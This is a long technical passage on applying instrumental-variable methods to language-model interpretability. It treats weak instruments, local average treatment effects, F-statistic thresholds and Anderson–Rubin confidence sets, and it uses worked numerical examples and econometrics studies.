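Some language models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The routing normally depends on the token's activations, so it depends on the same content as the confounders do. In some designs the routing is partly random, because noise is added to the router or each expert can take only a limited number of tokens at once. Even then, the chosen expert adds a vector to the residual stream that changes many features.

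Rounding errors also vary between runs. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total, and the order can depend on which other prompts the hardware is processing. These differences probably have little to do with a prompt's content. But they would make a very weak instrument because they are tiny, and an invalid one because they affect every activation in the network.

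### Differences between trained models

A number called the seed sets the random numbers that training starts from. Two models with the same design and data but different seeds end up with different features, and the seed has no connection to the prompts.

The closest parallel is Mendelian randomisation, which uses genetic variants as instruments. *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference* (2025) compares the random inheritance of variants at conception with the randomisation in a clinical trial. For example, a variant that affects cholesterol can help researchers estimate the effect of cholesterol on heart disease. This works if the variant has no other influence on the disease, which is plausible for some genes. Changing a model's seed is more like replacing the whole genome. It changes every weight, including those that determine how the later layers respond to A, so β may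 differ between models. The researcher must also find the matching direction in each model. Because the seed varies only between models, twenty trained models provide twenty independent values of the instrument, however many prompts each one processes.

Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, have the same problems and aren't random either. Nearly everything about a model changes as training goes on, so an association between a feature and an output across checkpoints may only show that both changed over time.

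### A second measurement of the same feature

Statisticians also use instruments to correct for measurement error, a use that Imbens mentions but sets aside as a separate literature. Suppose A is the true feature and a researcher has two noisy measurements of it:

A₁ = A + e₁,  A₂ = A + e₂

Errors in A₁ make the regression slope too small, because part of the variation in A₁ has nothing to do with Y. If the errors are unrelated to each other, to A and to Y, then A₂ can serve as an instrument for A₁:

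cov(A₂,Y)/cov(A₂,A₁) = cov(A,Y)/var(A)

The instrumental estimate is the slope that a regression on the true feature would give. If the running example had no confounding and each error had a variance of 0.25, regressing Y on A₁ would give 0.40, while using the instrument would give the true value of 0.5.

With the confounding restored, the correction makes the estimate worse, raising the slope on A₁ from 1.04 to 1.30 when the true effect is 0.5. The measurement error in A₁ had been offsetting part of the bias from confounding. Because A₂ contains A, it is related to the confounders as A is, so using it as an instrument can remove only the bias from measurement error.

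Software records activations almost exactly, so measurement error here mostly means that the researcher has the wrong direction for the feature. Two researchers might each estimate a direction for formal tone from a different set of labelled texts. Their errors could be independent if the errors came from the particular texts in each set, but both directions might also miss the same kind of formality, such as that of a solicitor's letter. The errors also include other features that the directions pick up, and those features may affect the model's reply.

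The table gives a verdict on each candidate, assuming in the last row that the errors meet the conditions above.

| Candidate | Does it move the feature? | Is it unrelated to the confounders? | Is the feature its only route to the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised prompt edit | Often only slightly | Yes | Doubtful |
| Feature in an earlier layer | Often strongly | No | No |
| Sampled token | Often only slightly | Yes, given its probability | Doubtful |
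| Dropout across a layer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dropout of the neuron being studied | Strongly | Yes | Yes |
| Choice of expert | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| Rounding errors | Barely | Probably | No |
| Training seed | Yes, but models are few | Yes | No |
| Checkpoint | Yes | No | No |
| Second measurement | Strongly | No, if the feature is confounded | Yes |

### Labels as instruments for concepts

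Interpretability researchers have come closest to using instruments in work on image classifiers. *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) studies concept bottleneck models, which predict human-readable concepts from an image, such as "has a green back", and then predict the label from those concepts. People annotate the concepts in the training images, and the setting of a photograph can mislead them. One annotator recorded a pelagic cormorant's back as definitely green, apparently because of reflections and the colour of the picture.

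The proposed causal graph has five variables. The label y is the bird's species, d is the true concepts, c is the concepts as annotated, x is the image and u is the unobserved confounder, such as the lighting:

y → d → x

d → c

u → c and u → x

y → x

The corresponding equations are

d = f₁(y) + ε_d

c = d + h(u)

x = f₂(u, d) + f₃(y) + ε_x

The arrows run from species to image because a bird's species determines what it looks like. Bahadori and Heckerman assume that u is independent of y and use the label as an instrument. Their algorithm has four steps:

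1. Predict the annotated concepts from the label alone. For the bird data, this means averaging the annotations for each species.
2. Train a network to predict these averages from the images.
3. Train a second network to predict the label from the predicted concepts.
4. Subtract each concept's overall average from its prediction, and rank the concepts by the result.

The averaging in step 1 removes the effect of u, because under the assumption the lighting has the same distribution for every species.

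The experiment used 11,788 photographs of 200 species, annotated for 312 concepts. The correct species was among the model's top five predictions for 49.3 per cent of photographs, compared with 39.5 per cent for the ordinary method. The average rank correlation between concepts predicted from the image and concepts predicted from the species rose from 0.406 to 0.508. That rise is weak evidence, because step 2 trains the network to reproduce the species averages. A better test removed the concepts that each method ranked lowest and retrained the part of the model that predicts the species. Accuracy fell less, relative to its starting level, under the new ranking. This shows that the ranking finds concepts that help to predict the species, but not how strongly each concept drives the output of an existing network.

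The label is relevant, since species differ in colour and shape, but the other two conditions are doubtful. Photographs of cormorants probably contain more water than photographs of warblers. If so, the background depends on the species and independence fails. Exclusion fails in the graph itself, because the instrument is meant to isolate the link from d to x, but the term f₃(y) lets the label affect the image directly. Bahadori and Heckerman deal with this by fitting the path through the concepts first and leaving the direct path to explain what remains, which credits the concepts with any variation that either path could explain. Averaging also erases real differences within a species, such as those between males and females.

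The label is an even worse instrument for estimating how strongly a concept drives the classifier's prediction. In an accurate classifier, the prediction nearly always matches the true label, so the outcome would be acting as its own instrument. The ratio would then be var(Y)/cov(A,Y). In the running example this is 1.58, further from the true 0.5 than the ordinary regression slope of 1.30.

### Data augmentation

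Machine-learning researchers often add altered copies of their data to a training set, such as rotated pictures of cats and dogs. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) treats the random angle of rotation as something close to an instrument. The angle changes the input x, is independent of the confounders, and can affect the label only through x, since x is the whole image.

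Unlike an ordinary instrument, the rotation angle carries no information about the outcome, because a rotated image of a cat still shows a cat. Textbooks seldom list this property as a condition because it normally follows from causal faithfulness, the assumption that effects never cancel. Akbar and colleagues call a variable "IV-like" if it meets the other conditions but may not meet this one.

Such a variable can't identify an effect on its own, but it can rule out some answers. In the previous section, three networks fitted the same recordings: F₁ = 0.5A, F₂ = 0.5B and F₃ = 3A − 2.5B. Suppose an augmentation moved B, left A alone and did not change the output. Only F₁ would survive. With thousands of coordinates and a few augmentations, many candidates would remain, so Akbar and colleagues choose among them by how well they predict. They look for the function h that minimises

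R_IV(h) + α·R_ERM(h)

R_IV is the prediction error when the researcher replaces h(x) with its average for each value of the instrument, R_ERM is the ordinary prediction error, and α sets the balance between them. The resulting estimate may still be biased in directions along which no augmentation moves x. Akbar and colleagues claim only that the method can reduce confounding bias.

Paraphrasing is the obvious augmentation for text, but the method assumes that augmentation doesn't change the outcome. This may hold if the outcome is the correct answer to a medical question. But an interpretability researcher studies the model's own answer, which changed for about one paraphrase in seven in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

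### Has anyone used instruments on a language model's activations?

A literature search, which was not exhaustive, found no study that uses an instrument to estimate the effect of a feature in a trained language model. Several studies combine language models and instruments for other purposes:

- Liang, Balasubramanian and Lai (2025), in *Transformers Handle Endogeneity in In-Context Linear Regression*, prove that a transformer can carry out a procedure that converges to the two-stage least squares solution. The instruments belong to the data in the prompt, and the transformer does the calculation.
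- In *IV Co-Scientist* (2026), language-model agents propose and criticise candidate instruments for other researchers' studies.
- *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* steers SAE features to generate texts that differ in one property, for use as treatments in later experiments. A researcher could use the steering itself as an instrument, but that requires access to the model's internal values.

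Interpretability researchers already make an assumption much like the exclusion restriction. Lin and Liu list "pathway exclusivity" among the unstated assumptions of patching, meaning that the patch does not activate other circuits that also affect the output.

### Which prompts does the estimate describe?

A valid instrument usually estimates the average effect over only the prompts where it changes the feature, rather than over all prompts. Imbens and Angrist (1994) derived the general result in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*. Imbens illustrates it with the trial described earlier, in which researchers sent randomly chosen physicians a letter about influenza vaccination. About 19 per cent of patients would have had the vaccine with or without the letter, and 69 per cent would not have had it in either case. The remaining 12 per cent, called compliers,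 would have had the vaccine only if their physician received the letter. Hospital visits were 1.5 percentage points lower in the group whose physicians received the letter. Dividing this by the share of compliers gives a fall of 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 9 points. This is the local average treatment effect, which is the average effect of the vaccine on compliers. For the average effect on all patients, the trial gives only bounds, which Imbens estimates at a fall of 24 percentage points and a rise of 64.

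A feature can rise by any amount, so prompts do not divide neatly into compliers and the rest. The estimate is the weighted average derived earlier, as *Doubly Robust Identification of Causal Effects of a Continuous Treatment* (2023) shows for continuous treatments.

Suppose half the prompts are business letters and half are messages to friends. Replacing "don't" with "do not" raises formal tone by 0.06 in the letters and by 0.02 in the messages. One unit of formal tone raises Y by 0.2 in the letters, where the model would be polite anyway, and by 1.4 in the messages. The averages over all prompts are

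change in A = (0.06 + 0.02)/2 = 0.04

change in Y = (0.06 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 1.4)/2 = 0.02

estimate = 0.02/0.04 = 0.5

These are the same shifts as in the running example, where every prompt had an effect of 0.5. Here no prompt has that effect, and the average over all prompts is 0.8. The letters get three quarters of the weight because the edit moves their tone three times as far. Steering every prompt by one unit would give 0.8 rather than 0.5, and the difference wouldn't mean either method had failed.

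If monotonicity fails, meaning that the edit raises the feature on some prompts and lowers it on others, the estimate can have the wrong sign. Suppose the edit raises formal tone by 0.12 in the letters but lowers it by 0.04 in the messages, perhaps because "do not" looks like shouting there. The average change in A is still 0.04, but the average change in Y is (0.12 × 0.2 − 0.04 × 1.4)/2 = −0.016. The estimate is then −0.016/0.04 = −0.4, although formal tone makes a polite reply more likely on every prompt.

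Imbens considers monotonicity plausible when the instrument works as an incentive, because few people do less of something when it becomes more attractive. He finds it less plausible when the instrument is random assignment to one of two administrators, since the one who is stricter overall may still approve some cases that the other would reject. A prompt edit is more like the choice of administrator, because a network may respond to the same words differently in different contexts, and nothing in its training rules out opposite responses. A few prompts that produce the opposite response do little harm if far more prompts produce the expected one and the responses are about equally strong.

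In the vaccination trial, nobody can tell which patients were compliers, because each physician either received the letter or did not. With minimal pairs, a researcher can run both versions of every prompt and see how the feature responds to each. The researcher can then check monotonicity directly, and can also divide the prompts into groups and estimate the effect in each, which in the first example would give 0.2 for letters and 1.4 for messages. The groups should be based on the prompts' content, because the ratio for a single prompt is unstable when the feature hardly moves.

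Some economists and statisticians doubt that the local average treatment effect is worth estimating. The economist Angus Deaton wrote that he found it hard to make any sense of it. Imbens replies that instruments are a second-best method for when the ideal experiment did not take place. He compares the situation to a drug trial that enrolled only men, where the researchers should report the result for men and acknowledge the limitation. Similarly, researchers who edit prompts should report how far the edit moved the feature on each kind of prompt, since these shifts determine which prompts' effects the estimate mostly reflects.

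## What goes wrong when the instrument barely moves the feature?

The formula β = cov(Z,Y)/cov(Z,A) uses exact covariances, but a researcher can only estimate them from a limited number of prompts. The estimation error hardly matters if the edit moves the feature a lot. But when the edit moves it only slightly, chance differences between the two groups of prompts make up much of the estimated first-stage slope. Dividing by that slope can then give an answer far from the truth, even if the instrument meets all three conditions.

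### Measuring an instrument's strength

Whether a first-stage slope of 0.02 is small depends on the noise and on the number of prompts. The concentration parameter combines them:

μ² = n·π²·var(Z)/var(V)

Here n is the number of independent prompts, and μ is the true first-stage slope divided by its standard error. In the running example, π = 0.02 and both variances are 1, so μ² is 4 with 10,000 prompts and 400 with a million.

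We can't observe μ² directly, but the first-stage F-statistic estimates it. With one instrument, F is the squared ratio of the estimated slope to its standard error. *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (Angrist and Kolesár, 2022) gives its average over repeated samples as μ² + 1. The extra 1 comes from noise, so a coin flip with no effect on the feature would still produce an F of 1 on average. In the example, the expected F is 5 with 10,000 prompts and 401 with a million. With K instruments, the expected F is about μ²/K + 1.

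Huang, Chandra and Malkhasyan (2020) explain in *Weak Instrumental Variables* that the concentration parameter, μ², plays the role that sample size does in simpler problems. The larger it is, the closer the estimates come to a normal distribution. Here it is small even with 10,000 prompts, so the estimates may be far from normally distributed. The F from any single sample is also only a rough guide to μ². When μ² is 4, about 98 per cent of samples give an F between 0 and 16.

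### Dividing by a noisy number

Let v be the sample average of Z·V and e the sample average of Z·ε. Both would be zero in an infinite sample. With 10,000 prompts each has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the estimates are

π̂ = 0.02 + v

β̂ = 0.5 + e/(0.02 + v)

The denominator is only two standard deviations from zero. In about 2 per cent of samples it lies within 0.002 of zero, and the error e is then multiplied by at least 500 instead of the usual 50. About one sample in thirty gives an estimate more than 5 units from the true effect of 0.5. The usual formula gives the estimate a standard deviation of 0.5, so an error that large would practically never occur if the estimates were normally distributed.

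The one-instrument estimator has such heavy tails that it has no mean. Its denominator can fall arbitrarily close to zero, and the average of 1/|x| over any interval around zero is infinite. If the study were repeated many times, the average of the estimates would not converge as more were added. Statisticians therefore describe this estimator by its median.

Confounding makes matters worse because it links the two errors. V and ε have a correlation of 0.8, so e and v do too, and e can be written as 0.8v + u, where u is unrelated to v:

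β̂ = 0.5 + 0.8·v/(0.02 + v) + u/(0.02 + v)

If the edit had no effect on the feature, the 0.02 would disappear, the middle term would equal 0.8, and the estimate would centre on 1.3, the OLS slope. By chance, one group of prompts always contains slightly more formal content than the other. That content raises both A and Y, as in an ordinary regression, and nothing else would separate the groups. With a strong instrument, v is tiny compared with π, so the middle term is close to zero.

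Between these extremes, the error depends on luck in the first stage. Angrist and Kolesár show that, for a given first-stage t-statistic t, the expected error is the OLS bias multiplied by (t − μ)/t. For 10,000 prompts and a true effect of 0.5, this gives the following:

| Estimated first-stage slope | Typical estimate of β | Typical standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.30 | 1.71 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
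| 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

Slopes above and below 0.02 are equally common, so the errors nearly balance and the median estimate is about 0.53. The small remaining bias comes from the 2 per cent of samples in which the estimated slope has the wrong sign and the typical error is larger than the OLS bias. Discarding these samples roughly halves the median bias, and Angrist and Kolesár prove that no other cut-off on the first-stage t-statistic does better. Discarding them requires knowing in advance which way the instrument should move the feature, as a researcher might for "do not" and formal tone.

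The last column of the table shows the more serious problem. The standard error is

standard deviation of (Y − β̂A) / (√n·|π̂|)

An overestimated first-stage slope makes the denominator larger and pulls β̂ towards the OLS slope, which makes the residuals Y − β̂A as small as possible. The estimates that have moved furthest towards OLS therefore look the most precise. In the bottom row, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from 0.55 to 1.25 and misses the true effect. Overall, a test that should reject the true value in 5 per cent of samples rejects it in about 9 per cent, almost always because the estimate is too high.

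### Why a large sample is not always enough

Standard large-sample theory does not account for these problems because it holds π fixed as n grows. This makes μ² grow without limit, so any instrument that has an effect eventually becomes strong. With a weak instrument, the theory therefore describes a much larger sample than the researcher has.

Staiger and Stock (1997), in *Instrumental Variables Regression with Weak Instruments*, instead let the first-stage slope shrink as the sample grows:

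π = C/√n

With this choice, μ² is the same at every sample size, so F stays of the same order, as Londschien notes. In the running example C is 2, so going from 10,000 prompts to a million would reduce the slope from 0.02 to 0.002 and leave μ² at 4.

The assumption that an edit's effect shrinks towards zero as researchers collect more prompts is a mathematical device for obtaining a limit in which the denominator stays noisy, not a claim about real edits. In that limit, the one-instrument estimate is a ratio of two correlated normal variables, as in the calculations above, even if V and ε are not normal. Staiger and Stock found that their approximations worked well with only 10 to 20 observations per instrument. As Stock, Wright and Yogo emphasise in *A Survey of Weak Instruments and Weak Identification*, the estimate can remain non-normal in very large samples, because its distribution depends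 on μ² and not on n alone.

### Many weak instruments

A researcher with one weak instrument might try adding more. Suppose each prompt contains twenty independent edits, such as a contraction, a greeting and a choice between "buy" and "purchase", and each edit has a first-stage slope of 0.01. With 10,000 prompts, each edit adds 1 to the concentration parameter, for a total of 20, and the expected first-stage F-statistic is about 2.

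With more instruments than features, two-stage least squares does have a mean, and its bias is easy to approximate. In the matrix notation introduced earlier, the error is

β̂ − β = AᵀPε / AᵀPA

Stage one fits the feature to all twenty edits, and each edit fits a little of V by chance. Because V and ε are correlated, each chance fit adds 0.8 on average to the numerator of the bias, for a total of 16. The edits' real effects add 20 to the denominator, and the chance fits add another 20. The bias is therefore about 16/40 = 0.4, half the OLS bias of 0.8, and the estimates centre near 0.9.

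In general,

bias of 2SLS ≈ OLS bias/(1 + μ²/K)

The denominator is the expected F, so 1/F roughly estimates the share of the OLS bias that remains. Adding instruments that contribute nothing to μ² increases the bias.

The standard error again does not indicate the problem. It is typically 0.11 here, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.68 to 1.12. With one weak instrument, the interval usually widens as the estimate becomes less reliable, but with many weak instruments the chance fits in the denominator keep it narrow.

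The researcher could avoid most of this bias by deciding before the analysis to use the number of formal edits in each prompt as a single instrument. Since the twenty edits have equal effects, the count has the same μ² of 20, but stage one estimates one slope instead of twenty, so the expected F rises to 21 and the median bias is negligible. If some of the edits lowered formal tone, the count would be a weaker instrument, so the researcher would need to know the direction of each effect.

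### The quarter-of-birth study

A study of schooling and wages led economists to take this problem seriously. In 1991 Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used quarter of birth as an instrument for years of education. American children born later in the year start school younger, so laws that set a minimum leaving age keep them in school slightly longer.

Quarter of birth has a small but clear effect on schooling in census data. Among 329,509 men born in the 1930s, those born in the first quarter of the year had 0.106 fewer years of schooling than the others, and their log weekly wages were 0.011 lower. The ratio of these differences implies that a year of schooling raises wages by about 10 per cent, compared with 7 per cent from ordinary regression. The first-stage t-statistic is about 8, so F is above 60.

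Some of the estimates in Angrist and Krueger's 1991 study used 180 instruments, which they made by combining quarter of birth with other characteristics. Bound, Jaeger and Baker (1993), in *The Cure Can Be Worse than the Disease*, argued that these estimates might suffer from finite-sample bias. They also suggested that quarter of birth might be related to wages in ways other than through schooling.

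In a test that Krueger himself had suggested, they replaced each man's real quarter of birth with a randomly generated one and reran the analysis. Angrist and Kolesár recount that the estimates and standard errors were much like the original ones. The fake instruments had a μ² of zero, so two-stage least squares reproduced the confounded association between schooling and wages. Anyone who saw only the results would have thought the instruments were informative.

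If the other 179 instruments had added nothing to a μ² of about 60, μ²/K would have been a third and two-stage least squares would have had three quarters of the OLS bias. In Staiger and Stock's reanalysis of the data, the estimates with many instruments approached the OLS estimate, which was 6 per cent in their specifications. An estimator less prone to this bias, used with fewer instruments, gave 8 to 10 per cent, with a typical 95 per cent interval of 5 to 15 per cent. The single-instrument version of the study is therefore fairly robust to this criticism.

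Bound and colleagues warned in the published version of their critique that large data sets do not necessarily prevent finite-sample bias. They recommended reporting the first-stage F and the share of the variation in the treatment that the instruments explain. Economists now routinely report F.

An interpretability researcher could repeat the random-instrument test by shuffling the record of which prompt received which edit. If two-stage least squares gives a similar estimate and standard error after shuffling, the edits contributed little information to the original result.

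### How large should F be?

Many economists treat an instrument as strong if F exceeds 10. Londschien traces this rule to Staiger and Stock, who found that when the expected F is above 10, the bias is at most a tenth of the OLS bias and the usual 95 per cent intervals cover the truth at least 85 per cent of the time. Researchers have often read those intervals as if they covered it 95 per cent of the time.

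In *Valid t-Ratio Inference for IV*, Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2022) worked out how to construct a true 95 per cent interval with one instrument. In the first version, from 2020, they considered a researcher who reports the usual interval when F exceeds 10 and otherwise concludes that the effect could be anything. A nominal 5 per cent test then rejects the true value up to 11.3 per cent of the time. To bring that rate down to 5 per cent, the researcher must either raise the threshold for F from 10 to 104.7 or keep it at 10 and widen the interval from 1.96 to 3.43 standard errors on each side.

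A single threshold wastes data, so Lee and colleagues also provide a table in which the multiplier falls smoothly as F rises. It is 6.85 at an F of 5 and reaches 1.96 at an F of 104.7. No finite multiplier works when F is below 3.84.

If a sample of 10,000 prompts in the running example gave an F of 5, an estimate of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.5, the corrected interval would run from −2.9 to 3.9, compared with −0.5 to 1.5 for the usual interval. In nearly half of samples of this size, F would fall below 3.84 and the corrected interval would include every possible effect.

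Lee and colleagues applied the correction to 61 papers published in the *American Economic Review* between 2013 and 2019. For a quarter of the estimates, the corrected standard error was at least 49 per cent larger. About a quarter of the statistically significant results with F above 10 were no longer significant after the correction.

Angrist and Kolesár object that these thresholds guard against a worst case that economists rarely meet. The corrections must hold for every possible correlation ρ between V and ε, including 1. However weak the instrument, the usual 5 per cent test rejects a true value at most 5 per cent of the time if ρ is below 0.565 in absolute value, and less than 10 per cent of the time if it is below 0.76. With one instrument, a weaker first stage usually increases the standard error, which is enough protection unless confounding is severe.

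They support this with three well-known studies, one of them the quarter-of-birth study. The others estimated the effect of a third child on mothers' employment and the effect of class size on test scores. The largest estimated correlation was 0.47. Angrist and Kolesár also give a general reason to expect moderate values. When the treatment explains little of the outcome,

ρ ≈ (σ_A/σ_Y)·(OLS slope − β)

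where σ_A and σ_Y are the standard deviations of the treatment and the outcome. This is the difference between two terms, one for the observed association and one for the causal effect, and both are usually small in economics. Schooling, for example, explains only a modest share of the variation in wages.

The argument does not transfer well to features in a network. The activations determine the output exactly, and Guo and colleagues found that the other features typically predict about 99 per cent of a feature's variance, so nothing keeps the correlation between V and ε low. In the running example it is 0.8, above both of Angrist and Kolesár's limits. Lee and colleagues calculate that, at this correlation, the usual test can reject a true value up to 13 per cent of the time if the instrument is nearly irrelevant. The approximate formula for ρ would give 0.56, just inside the safe range.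 It is wrong here because it does not account for a feature that explains 82 per cent of the variance of Y.

The way researchers choose features adds to the difficulty. To test whether a feature has no effect, a researcher assumes β is zero, which makes ε equal to Y. With a weak instrument, the relevant correlation is then the one between A and Y. Researchers often study a feature because it is strongly associated with the output, so many of the features they most want to test would have a correlation above 0.565. In the example, the correlation is 0.91.

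Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2023) make a related point about economics in their reply, *What to do when you can't use '1.96' Confidence Intervals for IV*. For each data set, the usual test is safe for a range of hypothetical effects, and a researcher who relies on it must already know that the true effect lies in that range. Zero lay outside the range for 29 per cent of 62 published estimates with F below 18. In the running example, the range is about 0.89 to 1.71, which includes the OLS slope of 1.3 but neither zero nor the true effect of 0.5.

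The same paper narrows the disagreement by using an estimate of the correlation, ρ̂, alongside F. The usual interval is safe if

F > 10 + 100·|ρ̂|

When confounding is mild, this threshold is not far above the old rule of 10, but it is 90 at a correlation of 0.8. In the example, the expected F reaches 10 with 22,500 prompts, 90 with about 222,000 and 104.7 with about 259,000. The dispute therefore matters a lot to an economist with a fixed data set, but much less to a researcher who can generate another 200,000 prompts.

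Researchers also disagree about which errors matter. Some critics of the usual test point out that most of its false rejections occur when the estimate is too close to OLS. Angrist and Kolesár reply that, by the conventional standard, an interval is reliable if it contains the true value often enough, regardless of which side it misses on. That standard seems too lenient for deciding whether a feature matters, because the errors would tend to confirm the confounded association that led the researcher to the feature.

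Both sides agree that researchers should not use F to decide whether to report a study. Selecting for a high F selects the samples in which chance has made the instrument look stronger than it is. With 10,000 prompts, about one sample in eight would have an F above 10. By the formula for the expected error, the typical estimate in those samples would be at least 0.79, when the true effect is 0.5. A researcher who tried many prompt edits, kept those with the highest F and estimated the effect on the same data would have the same problem. Choosing the edits on one set of prompts and estimating the effect on another would avoid it.

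### Do cheap activation data solve the problem?

In the running example, a large enough sample solves the weak-instrument problem. A million prompts give an expected F of 401, well above every threshold in the dispute, and a standard error of about 0.05. Minimal pairs give a stronger first stage with less computation. In the earlier illustration, 5,000 pairs (10,000 runs) put the first-stage shift 28 standard errors from zero, which is a μ² of about 800. However, adding prompts does not remove the bias that arises if the instrument also affects the output by a route other than the feature.

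The relevant sample size is the number of independent observations, which can be much smaller than the number of rows in the data. Andrews, Stock and Sun (2018) warn in *Weak Instruments in IV Regression* that many weak-instrument methods assume independent data, while real data are often clustered. Activation data are clustered when a researcher records the feature at every token, because all the tokens in a prompt share the same edit and much of the same content.

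Suppose that the researcher records 100 tokens from each of 10,000 prompts, which makes a million rows, and that V has a correlation of 0.5 between any two tokens in the same prompt. The variance of the estimated first-stage slope is then larger than it would be with independent rows by a factor of

1 + (100 − 1) × 0.5 = 50.5

The million tokens carry about as much information as 20,000 independent ones, so μ² is about 8 instead of 400. Software that treated the tokens as independent would report an F of around 450, when the correct expected value is about 9. Even an edit with no effect on the feature would produce an average reported F of about 50, and would pass the threshold of 10 about two times in three.

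Standard errors clustered by prompt correct the F-statistic. Lee and colleagues' thresholds remain valid with clustered data as long as the first stage and the final estimate use the same kind of standard error. Prompts from a shared template need this correction only if one coin flip decides the edit for the whole template. If each prompt gets its own flip, similar content does not make the chance errors in the two groups add up in the same way. Running an identical prompt again adds no information, because the network computes the same activations.

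Rare features cause a different shortage. Many SAE features are zero on most inputs, and an edit that slightly changes the strength of an active feature may do nothing when the feature is inactive. Suppose a feature is active in one prompt in a thousand, with an average squared value of 1 when active, and the edit has a slope of 0.02 in those prompts only. Across all prompts, the slope is 0.00002 and the variance of the feature is about 0.001, so a million prompts give

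μ² = 1,000,000 × 0.00002²/0.001 = 0.4

That is as strong as a thousand prompts would be for a feature that was always active. Reaching a μ² of 400 would take a billion prompts.

A better approach is to collect prompts in which the feature is likely to be active, chosen without using the edited runs. The researcher can select them by topic or by the feature's activity on an unedited version of each prompt. If the selection depends on the feature's activity after the edit, changing "don't" to "do not" may bring in borderline prompts that would otherwise have been left out. The "do not" and "don't" groups would then differ in content, and the instrument would no longer be independent of the confounders. With either of the valid selection methods, the estimate describes the effect in prompts of the selected kind.

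## Which methods stay valid when instruments are weak?

The usual 95 per cent interval fails with a weak instrument because it relies on a ratio whose denominator, the first-stage slope, may be close to zero. In 1949 T. W. Anderson and Herman Rubin published a test that avoids this division, and its error rate does not depend on the instrument's strength. Several later methods build on this test.

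### Testing one proposed effect at a time

Choose a proposed value b for the effect, subtract bA from the output, and substitute the two equations of the model:

Y − bA = (β − b)πZ + (β − b)V + ε

If b is the true effect, only ε remains, and independence and exclusion make ε unrelated to Z. The researcher therefore regresses Y − bA on Z and tests whether the slope is zero. With one instrument of variance 1, the Anderson–Rubin (AR) statistic is the square of that slope divided by its standard error:

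AR(b) = n(τ̂ − bπ̂)²/σ̂²(b)

Here τ̂ is the estimated reduced-form slope, π̂ is the estimated first-stage slope, and σ̂²(b) is the residual variance of Y − bA. The 5 per cent test rejects b if AR(b) exceeds 3.84, which is 1.96². When b equals β, the statistic depends only on Z and ε, so π does not distort it, even when π is tiny.

A weak instrument reduces the test's power to reject wrong values. In the running example with 10,000 prompts, the slope at b = 0 is 0.01 with a standard error of 0.014, and the test rejects zero in only about 11 per cent of samples. When b is set to the OLS slope of 1.30, Y − bA varies much less, so the standard error falls to 0.006. The slope is then −0.016, and the test rejects in about 76 per cent of samples. This instrument is too weak to show that formal tone has an effect, but it can usually show that the OLS slope is wrong.

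### From the test to a confidence set

The 95 per cent confidence set contains every b that the test does not reject. Let s_A², s_Y² and s_AY be the variances and covariance of A and Y after regression on Z. Then AR(b) ≤ 3.84 becomes a quadratic inequality:

(nπ̂² − 3.84s_A²)b² − 2(nπ̂τ̂ − 3.84s_AY)b + (nτ̂² − 3.84s_Y²) ≤ 0

The first-stage F is nπ̂²/s_A², so the coefficient on b² equals s_A²(F − 3.84). If F is above 3.84, the parabola opens upwards and the set is the interval between its roots. If F is lower, the parabola opens downwards, and the set is either everything outside the roots or the whole number line. The table shows the result for samples in which the estimate is 0.5 and the error variances match the running example.

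| First-stage F | Usual interval | AR set |
|---|---|---|
| 401 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 20 | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.2 to 0.8 |
| 6 | −0.3 to 1.3 | −2.9 to 1.0 |
| 3 | −0.6 to 1.6 | all values except 1.2 to 7.1 |
| 1 | −1.5 to 2.5 | all values |

The sets extend further below 0.5 than above it because Y − bA varies least when b is near the OLS slope of 1.30, which makes a small remaining association with Z easy to detect there. Even the unbounded set at an F of 3 excludes that slope.

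For very large b, Y − bA is nearly proportional to A, so testing b is essentially a test of whether Z is related to A. When F is below 3.84, that relationship is not significant and the test cannot reject any sufficiently large effect, so the confidence set is unbounded. With 10,000 prompts, this happens in about 48 per cent of samples. The set contains every value in about 6 per cent of samples, and in the other unbounded cases it excludes only a finite range.

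### Why an unbounded set is the right answer

If the edit had no effect on the feature, the data would consist of A = V and Y = βV + ε. A different effect b′, with the error ε + (β − b′)V, would produce exactly the same data. A valid 95 per cent confidence set must therefore include any given number, however large, in at least 95 per cent of samples, and a method that always gives a finite interval can't do this. An edit with a tiny effect produces almost the same data, so the problem remains when π is close to zero.

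Leon Gleser and Jiunn Hwang proved a result of this kind in 1987 for regressions with measurement error and related models, and Jean-Marie Dufour extended the argument to instrumental variables in 1997. The usual interval is always finite, so its coverage must be close to zero for some combinations of effect and confounding. Angrist and Kolesár defend that interval by limiting the correlation between V and ε, which rules out very distant effects, so the argument doesn't apply.

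Kang, Peck and Keele (2018), in *Inference for Instrumental Variables*, treat an infinite confidence interval as a warning that the data contain little information. They accept that researchers may use prior knowledge to narrow the interval, but ask them to report both the original and the narrowed one. For a feature, that knowledge might be the largest change in output seen in any steering experiment.

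The test can also be derived from random assignment alone. The researcher compares the difference in the average of Y − bA between the two groups with the differences that other random assignments could have produced. This does not require normal errors or the same effect on every prompt. Without the exclusion restriction, the confidence set still covers the ratio of the edit's average effects on Y and A, but that ratio is no longer the effect of the feature.

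### Combining several instruments

With K instruments, the AR test checks whether any of them predicts Y − bA:

K·AR(b) = (n − K)·(Y − bA)ᵀP(Y − bA)/(Y − bA)ᵀ(I − P)(Y − bA)

P is the matrix of fitted values from the previous sections and I is the identity matrix. The critical value comes from a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom, so it rises from 3.84 for one instrument to 31.4 for twenty. In the example with twenty weak edits, the test rejects a zero effect in about 11 per cent of samples. With a single instrument that counts the formal edits, it would reject in about 35 per cent, because it would test for one pattern of association instead of twenty.

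The *Lagrange multiplier* (LM) test recovers some of this power by combining the instruments into one, weighted by their estimated effects on the feature. Chance errors in those weights would normally be correlated with ε, so for each proposed b the test first removes from A the part correlated with the residuals of Y − bA. The critical value then stays at 3.84 for any fixed number of instruments. But the LM statistic is zero at the worst-fitting value of b as well as the best-fitting one, so the confidence set can include a separate range of implausible values.

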